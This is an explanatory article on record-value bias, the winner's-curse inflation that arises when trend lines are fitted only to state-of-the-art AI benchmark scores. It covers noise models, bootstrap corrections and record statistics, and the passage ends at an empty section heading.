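# Record-value bias when trend lines are fitted to state-of-the-art scores

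## Scores, noise and the line through the best models

Record-value bias is an error in trend lines fitted to record-breaking scores. In artificial intelligence, the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to test successive models. Many charts of progress include only the models that beat everything released before them. Because luck plays some part in every benchmark score, these models have, on average, been luckier than the rest, and a line fitted to their scores reflects both luck and real progress.

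Statisticians call the underlying effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study it in *SOTA or Luck?* on language model leaderboards, where readers look at the top score on a single day. A trend chart uses the top score at every date, then extends the trend into years with no scores yet.

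### From test results to a forecast date

To make such a chart, an evaluator runs each model on the benchmark and scores it by the share of tasks it solves. An analyst then orders the models by release date and keeps only those that score strictly higher than every earlier release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this filter "SOTA on release", where SOTA means state of the art. It was the default in earlier analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. A model that passes the filter is a *record*. The *running maximum* is the highest score measured so far, as a function of time. On a chart it looks like a staircase, with each step starting at a record.

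The analyst fits a straight line, y = a + bt, to the records, where t is the release date and b is the rate of progress. Ordinary least squares chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The line reaches a threshold c at the *crossing date*, t = (c − a)/b.

When a quantity grows by a constant factor, the analyst fits the line to its logarithm, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used this method to find a doubling time of 212 days for the length of software task that models released between 2019 and early 2025 could complete. Extending the line, they expected models to reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Growth has been faster since early 2025.

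That quantity is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

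The other long series is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The method fits these values so that an S-shaped function of α(C − D) matches the models' scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI now fits 59 benchmarks and publishes values for 264 models, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

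### True score and noise

Every point on these charts is an estimate, and the simplest useful description of it is

measured score = true score + noise.

A model's *true score* is the average it would get over endless runs and endless tasks of the same kind. *Noise* is the difference between the measured score and that average. A model has a true score only relative to a particular distribution of tasks. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, it acknowledged that the new pool of tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) accordingly defines the horizon only relative to a distribution of tasks.

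Noise enters a score at several points. The benchmark's builders might have chosen other, equally suitable tasks. The model might have answered differently on another run, since language models generate answers partly at random. A grader may mark a right answer wrong, and the evaluator's settings (the prompt wording, tools and time limit) may happen to suit one model better than another.

For the tasks and the run together, the size of the noise follows from a short formula. If a model solves a share p of N tasks, with one run per task, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). SWE-bench Verified, a much-used benchmark, has 500 software engineering tasks, and its leaders stood at about 79% in the snapshot that Xu and colleagues analysed. The formula gives

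√(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A benchmark with four times as many tasks would halve this.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two parts of that figure, the noise from individual runs and the noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first. For example, on METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, the choice of tasks accounts for two thirds of the variance of a single-run score and the run for one third. METR's six runs per task would then lower the standard error by only about 15% compared with a single run.

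The formula leaves out graders and settings, so 1.8 points is probably too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

None of this makes a single model's score misleading if someone chose the model before seeing its score. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and it averages zero. But as Xu and colleagues point out, sorting models by score introduces a selection effect that no single model's standard error can capture. Drawing an error bar of 1.8 points on either side of the top score does not correct the upward bias in the score itself.

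### Shared noise and model-specific noise

Some noise doesn't help a model set a record, because it raises or lowers all the models' scores together. Wang gives the example of two students who sit exams in different years. One scores 50% and the other 60%, but the second may have had an easier paper. If both sit the same paper, easy questions raise both scores, so the ten-point gap is better evidence that the second student is stronger.

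The same holds for models. Split the noise into a part s that every model shares and a part e that belongs to one model alone:

measured score = true score + s + e.

Subtracting one model's measured score from another's cancels s, so which model holds the record depends only on the true scores and each model's own noise. Comparing models can therefore select for model-specific noise but not for s.

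Wang reports a rule of thumb that, on SWE-bench Verified and many other benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one model's score. If the scores were independent, the variance of the difference would be twice as large, so about half of each score's variance must be common to both models. That leaves each model with noise of its own of roughly 1.8/√2, or 1.3 points. Most of this remaining noise usually comes from random variation between runs, so more runs per task would shrink it considerably.

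Shared noise typically shifts every point on the chart by a similar amount and leaves the slope unchanged, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust their growth rate more than the horizon of any particular model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, supports their view. A systematic error in the human task times, as large as the spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

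An error in a method common to all the models can still tilt the trend line. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its own curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less, so the mistake had distorted the slope. It did not come from selecting the best models, and a remedy for record-value bias would not have revealed it.

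Models also share noise only when they are tested on the same tasks. The models in ECI do not all have scores on the same benchmarks, so a benchmark that happens to overstate ability can raise some models' ECI scores and not others', and this acts as model-specific noise when records are set.

### Records without progress

A small example shows the effect of selection alone. Suppose six models, all with a true score of 70, come out at equal intervals. The noise in their scores is made up, but it sums to zero and has no trend.

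| Release | True score | Noise | Measured score | Running maximum | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | −1 | 69 | 69 | yes |
| 2 | 70 | +1 | 71 | 71 | yes |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 71 | no |
| 4 | 70 | +2 | 72 | 72 | yes |
| 5 | 70 | −3 | 67 | 72 | no |
| 6 | 70 | +1 | 71 | 72 | no |

A least-squares line through all six measured scores is exactly flat at 70. The line through the three records rises by 0.93 points per release. Someone who extended this line would expect a score of 80 shortly after the twelfth release, although the models have not improved and will not improve.

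Other made-up noise would give other numbers, but it could not make the records fall. Each record is by definition higher than the one before, so a line through two or more of them always slopes upward. Bad luck that might have balanced the good, such as the 67 of the fifth release, never reaches the fit. (The first release counts as a record whatever its luck, because it has no predecessors. Here its luck was bad, which makes the line steeper still.)

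Now suppose the benchmark's builders had happened to draw easy tasks that raised every model's score by four points. The measured scores become 73, 75, 74, 76, 71 and 75. The same three models hold the records, and the line moves up four points with the same slope.

Actual frontier models do improve, and a large enough improvement sets a record without luck. But many steps are small. On Epoch AI's list of ECI records, Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.48, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76. Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 161.59, which does not count as a record. These intervals may overstate how uncertain the order is, since some of the uncertainty is probably common to all three models. Still, a new set of tests could plausibly put them in a different order, and the trend line would then be fitted to different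 points.

### What the line is meant to show

Whether a line through the records is too high depends on what it is meant to track, and readers of published charts may want at least three different things. The first is the *best true score* available at each date, which is useful, for instance, for judging what the most capable model could do if misused. The second is the score of a *typical flagship release*, the main model that a leading company puts out. The third is the *highest reported score*, luck included, which is what matters to someone betting on when a leaderboard will first show 90%.

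Suppose five companies have flagship models with true scores of 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74, and the top measured score averages 75 over many repetitions of a noisy test. That average is the right estimate of the highest reported score, but it is one point above the best true score and five points above the typical flagship's true score. Of those five points, one comes from noise and four are the real difference between the best model and the middle one. A correction meant to recover the best true score should therefore remove only the one point, because lowering the records to the average model's level would also remove real ability.

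*Record-value bias* is the expected difference between a trend fitted to record scores and the trend that the fit is meant to estimate. It arises because noise helps determine which scores become records. Its size is undefined until the analyst specifies which trend to estimate.

When the target is the best true score so far, the running maximum of measured scores is on average at least as high as the target. The model with the best true score also took the test, so the running maximum is at least as high as that model's measured score, which is its true score plus noise. That noise averages zero because nobody picked the model for its measured score. The running maximum is strictly higher on average whenever another model has some chance of overtaking the best one through luck. Xu and colleagues measure the expected gap between the highest measured score and the true score of the model that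 achieved it. Since that model may not be the best one, their gap is an upper limit on the expected excess over the best true score.

The effect of this excess on a forecast depends on whether the excess changes over time. If the excess is the same at every date, it causes *level bias*, which raises the whole line by a constant amount. On a line that rises ten points a year, a level bias of one point makes every forecast crossing date about five weeks too early, however distant the threshold. If the excess grows or shrinks along the series, it causes *slope bias*, an error in the fitted rate of progress. A line that rises eleven points a year when the true rate is ten gives a crossing date about five weeks too early for a threshold ten points away, and five and a half months too early for one fifty points away.

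## How much luck the top score carries

How much luck inflates a top score depends on how noisy the scores are and how closely the best models are matched. One leaderboard from a single day is enough to estimate the inflation. The reasoning comes from auctions, where a winner who overestimates an item's value overpays for it.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore drilling leases because of the way auctions work. Each company bid according to its own estimate of a tract's value. Even if those estimates were right on average, the company with the highest estimate tended to win, so companies mostly won the tracts they had overvalued. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, traces the term "winner's curse" to their article. *On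 Competitive Bidding* later supported the argument with a mathematical model and showed that it holds much more generally.

Thaler (1988) suggests a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, and the winning bid will be above that value. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the field, notes that economists have often debated whether this curse exists. Bidders who foresee it can protect themselves by bidding less, but a benchmark score is not lowered to allow for it.

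In these auctions the prize is worth the same to every bidder, so the winner is the bidder with the largest error, as Arbuzov points out in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). Models on a leaderboard differ in ability, so the winner may also have won on merit. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) covers this more general case, in which a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler call the average shortfall the expected disappointment.

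One of their examples has three options, whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. The results depend on the spacing between the true values:

| Spacing of true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These values come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the 2006 paper. A simulation error had made the original figures much too low for options with different true values (0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of 1), so anyone who uses the 2006 figures will underestimate the problem.

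The table applies directly to benchmarks. Suppose each model's score has 1.3 points of independent noise, which is roughly the figure for SWE-bench Verified. If three models have the same true score, the winner's score is on average 1.1 points too high. If their true scores are 2.6 points apart, it is about 0.3 points too high.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". This moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. When ability and noise are both normally distributed, a simple formula gives the size of the adjustment.

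### The noise-share formula

Suppose the competing models' true scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance T, and each model's own noise is independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance E. The measured scores then have variance V = T + E, where E excludes noise that all the models share. The *noise share* is E/V, the fraction of this variance that comes from noise.

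Take any one model with a measured score x. Its noise and its measured score are jointly normal, so the best prediction of the noise is a straight line in x. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x, which is E/V, and the prediction is zero for a model with an average score. This gives

expected noise = (E/V) × (x − μ).

With a noise share of 20%, for example, a model that scores ten points above the average probably got about two of those points from luck.

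The same formula holds for the winner. The winner is simply the model with the highest measured score, and for someone who already has all the scores, learning which model won adds no information about its noise. So

expected noise in the winner's score = noise share × the winner's lead over the average.

The expected lead is M√V, where M is the average of the largest of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, one draw per model. M is 0.85 for three models (hence the first row of the table above), 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Multiplying the lead by the noise share gives ME/√V, which is equivalent to the expression in Arbuzov.

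The table below applies the formula to 20 models, again with 1.3 points of noise each. The models differ widely in one column and are nearly tied in the other.

| | Widely spread | Nearly tied |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 10 points | 1 point |
| Noise share | 1.7% | 63% |
| Winner's expected lead over the average | 18.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Expected noise in the winner's score | 0.3 points | 1.9 points |
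| Expected excess over the best true score | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |

The test is equally noisy in both columns, but the top score includes six times as much luck when the models are nearly tied. The number of models matters less, since going from 20 nearly tied models to 100 raises the expected noise in the top score only from 1.9 points to 2.6.

The last row applies to a line meant to track the best true score. On average, the top measured score is M√V above μ and the best true score is M√T above μ. The difference, M(√V − √T), equals the winner's expected noise if all the models are exactly tied. Otherwise it is smaller, and it approaches half of that noise as the models spread out. Subtracting all of the winner's noise would put the line too low, because the winner may not be the best model.

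### Crowding at the top

The formula's weak point is its assumption that ability is normally distributed. Leaderboards include many old and weak models, which make the overall spread large and the noise share small, while the leaders may be almost level. If 173 models had normally distributed true scores with a standard deviation of ten points, the best would typically be about three points ahead of the second. Among the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed, the first two were tied and the first seven were within 2.4 points. A noise share estimated from all 173 entries would be much too small for comparing the leaders.

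The top scores on a benchmark are often close. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated, meaning that the top five scores were close together relative to their uncertainty. However, its measure allows for a lot of uncertainty because it replaces the number of tasks with its square root. A benchmark of 500 tasks is treated as having about 22, so leaders seven points apart can count as equal.

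On 6 of the 14 leaderboards that Xu and colleagues audited, the scores of the top ten models (or of all the models, where there were fewer than ten) spanned no more than three standard errors. Ten models with identical true scores would show about the same range by chance. Some of these top models may still be further apart than this suggests, because Xu and colleagues used ordinary standard errors, which include noise common to all the models.

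### The bias at every rank

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues start from a table with one row per task and one column per model. They assume that the tasks are independent draws from a single distribution, but allow any correlation between models' results on the same task. Their method does not require ability to be normally distributed. The bias at a rank is the expected noise in the score of whichever model lands there.

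Their theory simplifies a leaderboard into tiers. Models in the same tier have identical true scores, and real gaps separate one tier from the next. With enough tasks, noise can only reorder models within a tier, and the bias at each rank is approximately

δ/√N,

where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on the rank's position within its tier. At the top of a tier δ is positive, and at the bottom it is negative. If five models tie, with 1.3 points of noise each, the expected biases from first to fifth are +1.5, +0.6, 0, −0.6 and −1.5 points. So a runner-up's score can be inflated too, which matters to an analyst who plots the top three models instead of the top one.

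As a benchmark grows, the bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the expected inflation in the top score to one point, 2,500 for half a point and 63,000 for a tenth of a point. These figures assume the pool of models stays the same.

A real gap between the leaders reduces the bias much faster than extra tasks do. For example, if two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% take a test of 500 tasks, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the weaker model wins 43% of the time. If the true scores are 50% and 60%, the average excess is less than a hundredth of a point.

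### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

Measuring the bias directly would require building the benchmark again and again from fresh tasks. The *bootstrap*, a standard statistical technique, draws from the existing tasks instead. Xu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the benchmark's N, with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Keep every model's result on each task drawn.
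2. Rank the models on this resample.
3. Take the winner's score on the resample and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N).

The result is the correction to subtract from the score at rank 1. The same steps give the corrections for the other ranks. The last multiplication is needed because a test of m tasks is noisier than one of N tasks.

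The ordinary bootstrap, in which m equals N, goes wrong when models are tied. Suppose two models have the same true score, but one scores two points higher on the 500 tasks by luck. The bootstrap treats that gap as real. The noise in a resample of 500 tasks is about the same size as the noise that created the gap, so the lucky model often stays ahead. Because it needs less new luck to win, the average in step 4 comes out too small.

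A smaller resample has more noise, but the accidental gap between the two models stays at two points. Each model therefore ranks first closer to half the time, as it should when the two are equally good. The proof requires m/N, the resample size as a fraction of the benchmark size, to approach zero as the benchmark grows. Under the assumption of tiers, the bias left after the correction then shrinks faster than 1/√N.

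No rule gives the best value of m for a real benchmark. Xu and colleagues use N to the power 0.9, which is 268 tasks out of 500. Much smaller resamples make real differences look like ties. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, almost no correction is needed, but the average correction is 0.18 points with resamples of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with resamples of 41. When the models are only half a point apart, the smaller resamples do better, leaving an average error of 0.05 points instead of 0.22.

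### Corrections on 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families, which cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers. The corrections at rank 1 range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven of them exceed one point. Half of the 14 appear here:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction (points) | Models in top tier |
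|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |

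The two largest corrections belong to benchmarks with only 50 tasks, as the square-root rule suggests. But the number of tasks explains only part of the difference. The retail and telecom tests each have 114 tasks and seven models, yet the retail correction is twelve times as large. The telecom leader scored well above the other models and came first in 94% of the resamples. Its score is also close to 100%, which leaves little room for noise.

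The SWE-bench Verified snapshot dates from February 2026. Each entry combines a language model with the agent software that runs it. Two entries, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, tie for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowers each to 78.3%. Because of the tie, this correction of 0.90 points is the average for ranks 1 and 2. The correction for rank 1 alone is 1.12 points, which is the better guide when a leaderboard has a single leader.

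The order of the leaders is also uncertain. In the resamples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry, which scored 78.8%, came first 26.4% of the time. For each entry, Xu and colleagues report a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its resampled positions. For both leaders, this range runs from first to sixth. They place entries in the same tier when all their ranges have at least one rank in common, which puts 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. With ranges that cover 95% of the positions, the top tier has 24 entries.

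The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points, the estimated inflation of the leading scores on the February 2026 leaderboard. A trend chart that keeps only records shows each rise as a data point, so noise could plausibly have produced the margins behind more than half of that year's data points. The seven new leaders may still have been better than the ones they replaced, because the scores they beat were probably inflated too. The 0.90 estimate also may not apply to 2025, when those entries faced a different leaderboard.

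### How well the correction works

In one of two tests of their method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the models on one half, and rescored the selected models on the other. The second half had no part in the selection, so its scores are free of selection bias. They repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the size of the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. At ranks 2 to 5 it removed about half of the error.

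The correction worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the winner's average error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the error fell only from 7.83 to 3.22, so the correction was much too small. On the pooled LiveBench tasks, where one model is far ahead, the correction made the error larger, turning an overstatement of 0.24 points into an understatement of 0.61.

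The second test was a simulation with known true scores. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model, with an ability for each entry and a difficulty for each task, to the SWE-bench Verified results and used it to generate 100 artificial benchmarks. The winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high, and the correction reduced this error to 0.21 points.

Correcting for selection removes the average error in the winner's score but leaves the ordinary noise, so the typical error (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

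Among the other corrections tested in the simulation, the ordinary bootstrap left a bias of 0.46 points. A correction based on half-splits left only 0.06, but it varied more from one artificial benchmark to the next, and its typical error was 1.64 points. Empirical Bayes was the least effective, leaving a bias of 1.10 points. It moves each score toward the leaderboard average, much as the noise-share formula does. It probably failed because, as explained above, the 173 entries differ so much in strength that the noise share looks small, even though the top entries are close.

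For SWE-bench Verified, the correction of 0.90 points is probably somewhat low. A test with half the tasks should have about √2 times the bias of the full test, so the 1.96 points found with half-splits correspond to about 1.4 points on the full benchmark, which agrees with the simulation. The resample size that Xu and colleagues chose also gives the smallest correction on every benchmark, out of the sizes they recommend considering. The others give 1.34 to 1.91 points for rank 1 on SWE-bench Verified.

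### Limits of the method

The correction accounts for the sampling of tasks. Xu and colleagues treat the models' published answers and the judges' marks as fixed, and they say that the effect of generating new answers or rerunning the judges needs a separate assessment. The resamples include some run-to-run noise, because each task's result comes from a particular run. They don't capture anything that shifts a model's results on all the tasks together, such as a prompt that happens to suit it or a judge that prefers its style. Adding more judges only partly reduces the effect of such preferences. In a simulated leaderboard of 20 models, Arbuzov found that extra judges reduced the winner's overstatement only down to a floor set by the judges' shared preferences.

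Xu and colleagues also warn that other biases can come from training on test questions, repeated submissions tuned to the benchmark, and selective reporting, including publishing only the best of several runs. Their correction would not remove these biases.

The estimates also assume that tasks are independent. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software repositories, and tasks from the same repository may favor the same models. Allowing for this raises the correction for rank 1 only from 1.12 points to 1.16, but it cuts the top tier from 13 entries to four, so the estimate of the inflation is more robust than the count of tied leaders. On the telecom test, the correction rises from 0.18 points to 1.05, although the higher figure is based on only three groups of tasks.

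Finally, the method can leave some bias or overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. It can also overcorrect when the winner is clearly ahead, as in the pooled LiveBench result. For such cases, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes an alternative method that produces a confidence interval instead of a corrected score. The interval extends further below the winning score than above it and approaches an ordinary error bar as the winner's margin grows.

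Such corrections need more care when applied to a time horizon or an ECI value. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains that corrections for the winner's curse generally assume the estimates were unbiased before selection. A plain average over tasks meets this condition under the sampling assumptions above, but a value from a fitted curve may not.

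### One date at a time

The 0.90-point correction for February 2026 cannot be used to estimate the correction for February 2025. The earlier leaderboard had fewer entries, which would tend to reduce the inflation, but its top scores were also lower and so closer to 50%, where noise is largest, and that would tend to increase it. The gaps between the leaders may have been wider or narrower too. A single ranking does not reveal how these effects balanced out, so it cannot show whether the inflation has grown or shrunk. To find out, an analyst has to track the noise in the leading score from one record to the next.

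## When selected luck changes the slope and when only the level

A *contender* is a model with a real chance of setting a record, and the *release cadence* is the number of contenders per year. If the release cadence and the noise in contenders' scores stay constant, luck adds about the same amount to every record and causes only level bias. If either changes along the series, luck also causes slope bias. Most of the theory comes from research on sports and weather records.

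### When nothing improves

Suppose all models have the same true score and only independent noise separates their measured scores. The nth release then sets a record with probability 1/n, because the n scores are interchangeable and each is equally likely to be the highest. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017) show in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* that this holds for any continuous noise distribution.

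The expected number of records among n releases is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58 when n is large. On average, ten releases produce 2.9 records, 100 produce 5.2 and 1,000 produce 7.5. For 100 releases the standard deviation is 1.9, so seven records among 100 equally good models would not be unusual.

Records become rarer, but the highest score keeps rising slowly. In *"Weather" Records*, Schmittmann and Zia calculate that the average record after t observations grows roughly as ln t if the noise is exponential and as √(ln t) if it is normal. If the noise has an upper limit, the average record approaches that limit.

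If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score is on average 3.1 points too high after ten releases and 5.0 points too high after 100. At 20 releases a year, this error reaches 3.1 points in less than six months, then takes another four and a half years to grow by 1.9. A line fitted to the records therefore has a much larger false slope when the series is short.

### Steady progress

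In the *linear drift model*, the average score rises by a fixed amount at each release, and each score has independent noise from the same distribution. Ballerini and Resnick introduced the model to study sports in which athletes improve, according to Krug's *Records in a changing world*.

The second-newest release has an expected score one step below the newest, the release before that is two steps below, and so on. An old model needs a great deal of luck to still hold the top score, so extending the series further back raises the expected top score by less and less, and releases beyond a certain age hardly affect it.

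An exact answer requires a particular shape of noise. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, derive an exact answer for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Gumbel noise of scale b is at most y with probability exp(−e^(−y/b)), and its standard deviation is 1.28b. The Gumbel is useful here because multiplying these probabilities for several shifted Gumbel variables gives another Gumbel distribution with the same scale.

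Let the true score start at zero and rise by c times b per release. After n further releases, the top measured score is at most x only if all n + 1 scores are at most x. Since the noise is independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(top score ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x/b) × [1 + e^c + e^(2c) + … + e^(nc)]).

This is the original noise distribution moved up by b times the logarithm of the sum in square brackets. Over the same period the true score has risen by cbn. Subtracting that rise gives the expected excess of the top score over the trend:

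excess = b ln[1 + e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + … + e^(−cn)]

= b ln[(1 − e^(−c(n+1))) / (1 − e^(−c))].

(Gumbel noise averages 0.58b instead of zero, but this constant raises the trend and the top score equally, so it cancels.)

The sum in the first line is an effective number of contenders, K. The newest release counts as 1, a release whose true score is b lower counts as 0.37, and one 3b lower counts as 0.05. The excess is b ln K. Under Franke and colleagues' formula, the probability that the newest release sets a record is exactly 1/K.

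At the first release K is 1 and the excess is zero. As the series grows, K levels off at 1/(1 − e^(−c)), and the excess levels off at

−b ln(1 − e^(−c)).

The quantity in brackets is the long-run share of releases that set records. The excess is 0.69b when this share is one half and 2.3b when it is one tenth. With no progress (c = 0), K equals the number of releases, so the 1/n rule applies again and the excess keeps growing.

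Steady conditions therefore cause only level bias once the early rise is over. The formula describes the running maximum, not the records alone. For Gumbel noise, both have the same expected excess because the height of the top score is independent of whether the newest release set it, as Franke and colleagues point out.

The constant excess can also occur with noise other than Gumbel. Schmittmann and Zia expect that, under a steady upward drift, the record's distribution will settle into a fixed shape that moves up with the trend, and they confirm this for uniformly distributed noise. Ballerini and Resnick proved that the share of releases setting records approaches a constant above zero whenever the noise has a finite average, as Wergen (2012) reports in *Records in stochastic processes*.

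The model assumes that all contenders' true scores lie exactly on the trend, but in practice they differ. If an analyst includes those differences in b, the excess is measured from the typical contender, and only the noise share of that excess is luck.

### How long the early rise lasts

Suppose the true trend rises by 14 points a year and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so b is 1.56. The published 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI score implies a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, including shared noise.

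With 20 contenders a year, each step is 0.7 points and c is 0.45. In the long run, 36% of contenders set records, K is 2.8, and the excess is 1.6 points. With 60 contenders a year, each step is 0.23 points. The share of contenders that set records falls to 14%, K rises to 7.2, and the excess rises to 3.1 points.

| Releases after the first | Excess at 20 a year (points) | Excess at 60 a year (points) |
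|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 29 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Long run | 1.6 | 3.1 |

At the higher cadence, the excess takes more releases to settle but about the same time. It comes within 0.05b of its final value once the trend has risen by 3b, or about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise. Here that rise is 4.7 points and takes four months. On a benchmark where models gained only one point a year, the same rise would take nearly five years.

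Until then the excess grows and makes the slope too steep. With 20 contenders a year, a least-squares line fitted to the first year of the expected running maximum rises about 0.9 points a year too fast, an error of 6%. If the series lasts three years, the error is less than 1%.

An analyst can largely avoid this problem by identifying records from the benchmark's full history, even if the trend line covers only recent years. The first point in the fit then had to beat earlier models, so the excess from luck has already levelled off by that point.

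The level bias remains. On a line that rises 14 points a year, an excess of 1.6 points puts every crossing date about six weeks too early, and an excess of 3.1 points about eleven weeks too early.

### More contenders each year

Suppose the number of contenders rises from 20 a year to 60 over two years, while true progress stays at 14 points a year. The excess grows from 1.6 points to 3.1, which adds about 0.75 points a year to the slope, an error of 5%.

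When the field triples, the number of records rises only from 7.2 a year to 8.3, because each additional contender is less likely to set one. A chart that plots only the records would therefore barely show that the field had grown.

When there are many contenders, K is approximately the number of contenders per year times b, divided by the yearly progress. If the number per year grows by a constant percentage, the excess therefore rises by a nearly constant amount each year, at most b times the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The result looks like a straight line with a slightly wrong slope, so readers can't detect the problem by looking for curvature in the chart.

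This false progress inflates the trend by a larger percentage when real progress is slow. If the true trend rose by three points a year instead of 14, the same tripling of the cadence would add 0.83 points a year, or 28% of the true rise.

Gumbel noise somewhat exaggerates the effect because it has a longer upper tail than normal noise. With normal noise of the same standard deviation, numerical integration gives records that are on average 1.6 points too high at 20 contenders a year and 2.5 points too high at 60, which makes the slope about 0.5 points a year (3%) too steep.

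This bias appears only if the additional models are close to the frontier and progress per release shrinks. A model 3b behind the frontier adds only 0.05 to K. If three times as many releases brought three times as much progress, progress per release would stay the same, and so would the excess.

In 1975 Yang tried to explain the frequency of Olympic records by population growth alone, an extreme case in which the athletes do not improve. In Krug's account, the chance that a new batch of competitors includes a record-breaker is the size of that batch divided by the number of competitors so far, including the new ones. If each batch is larger than the last by a factor a, the chance approaches (a − 1)/a.

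Yang estimated that the population grew by a factor of about 1.08 from one Olympics to the next. At that rate, an event would have a new record at about 7% of Games, or once every 54 years. Actual records were much more frequent, so Yang concluded that population growth could not explain them.

The mechanism would matter more if the number of contenders grew faster. If that number doubled every year and true scores never changed, each year's new models would have a 50% chance of setting a new record. With Gumbel noise, the average top score would rise by b ln 2 a year, or 1.1 points in the example above, for as long as the doubling continued.

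### Changing noise and changing progress

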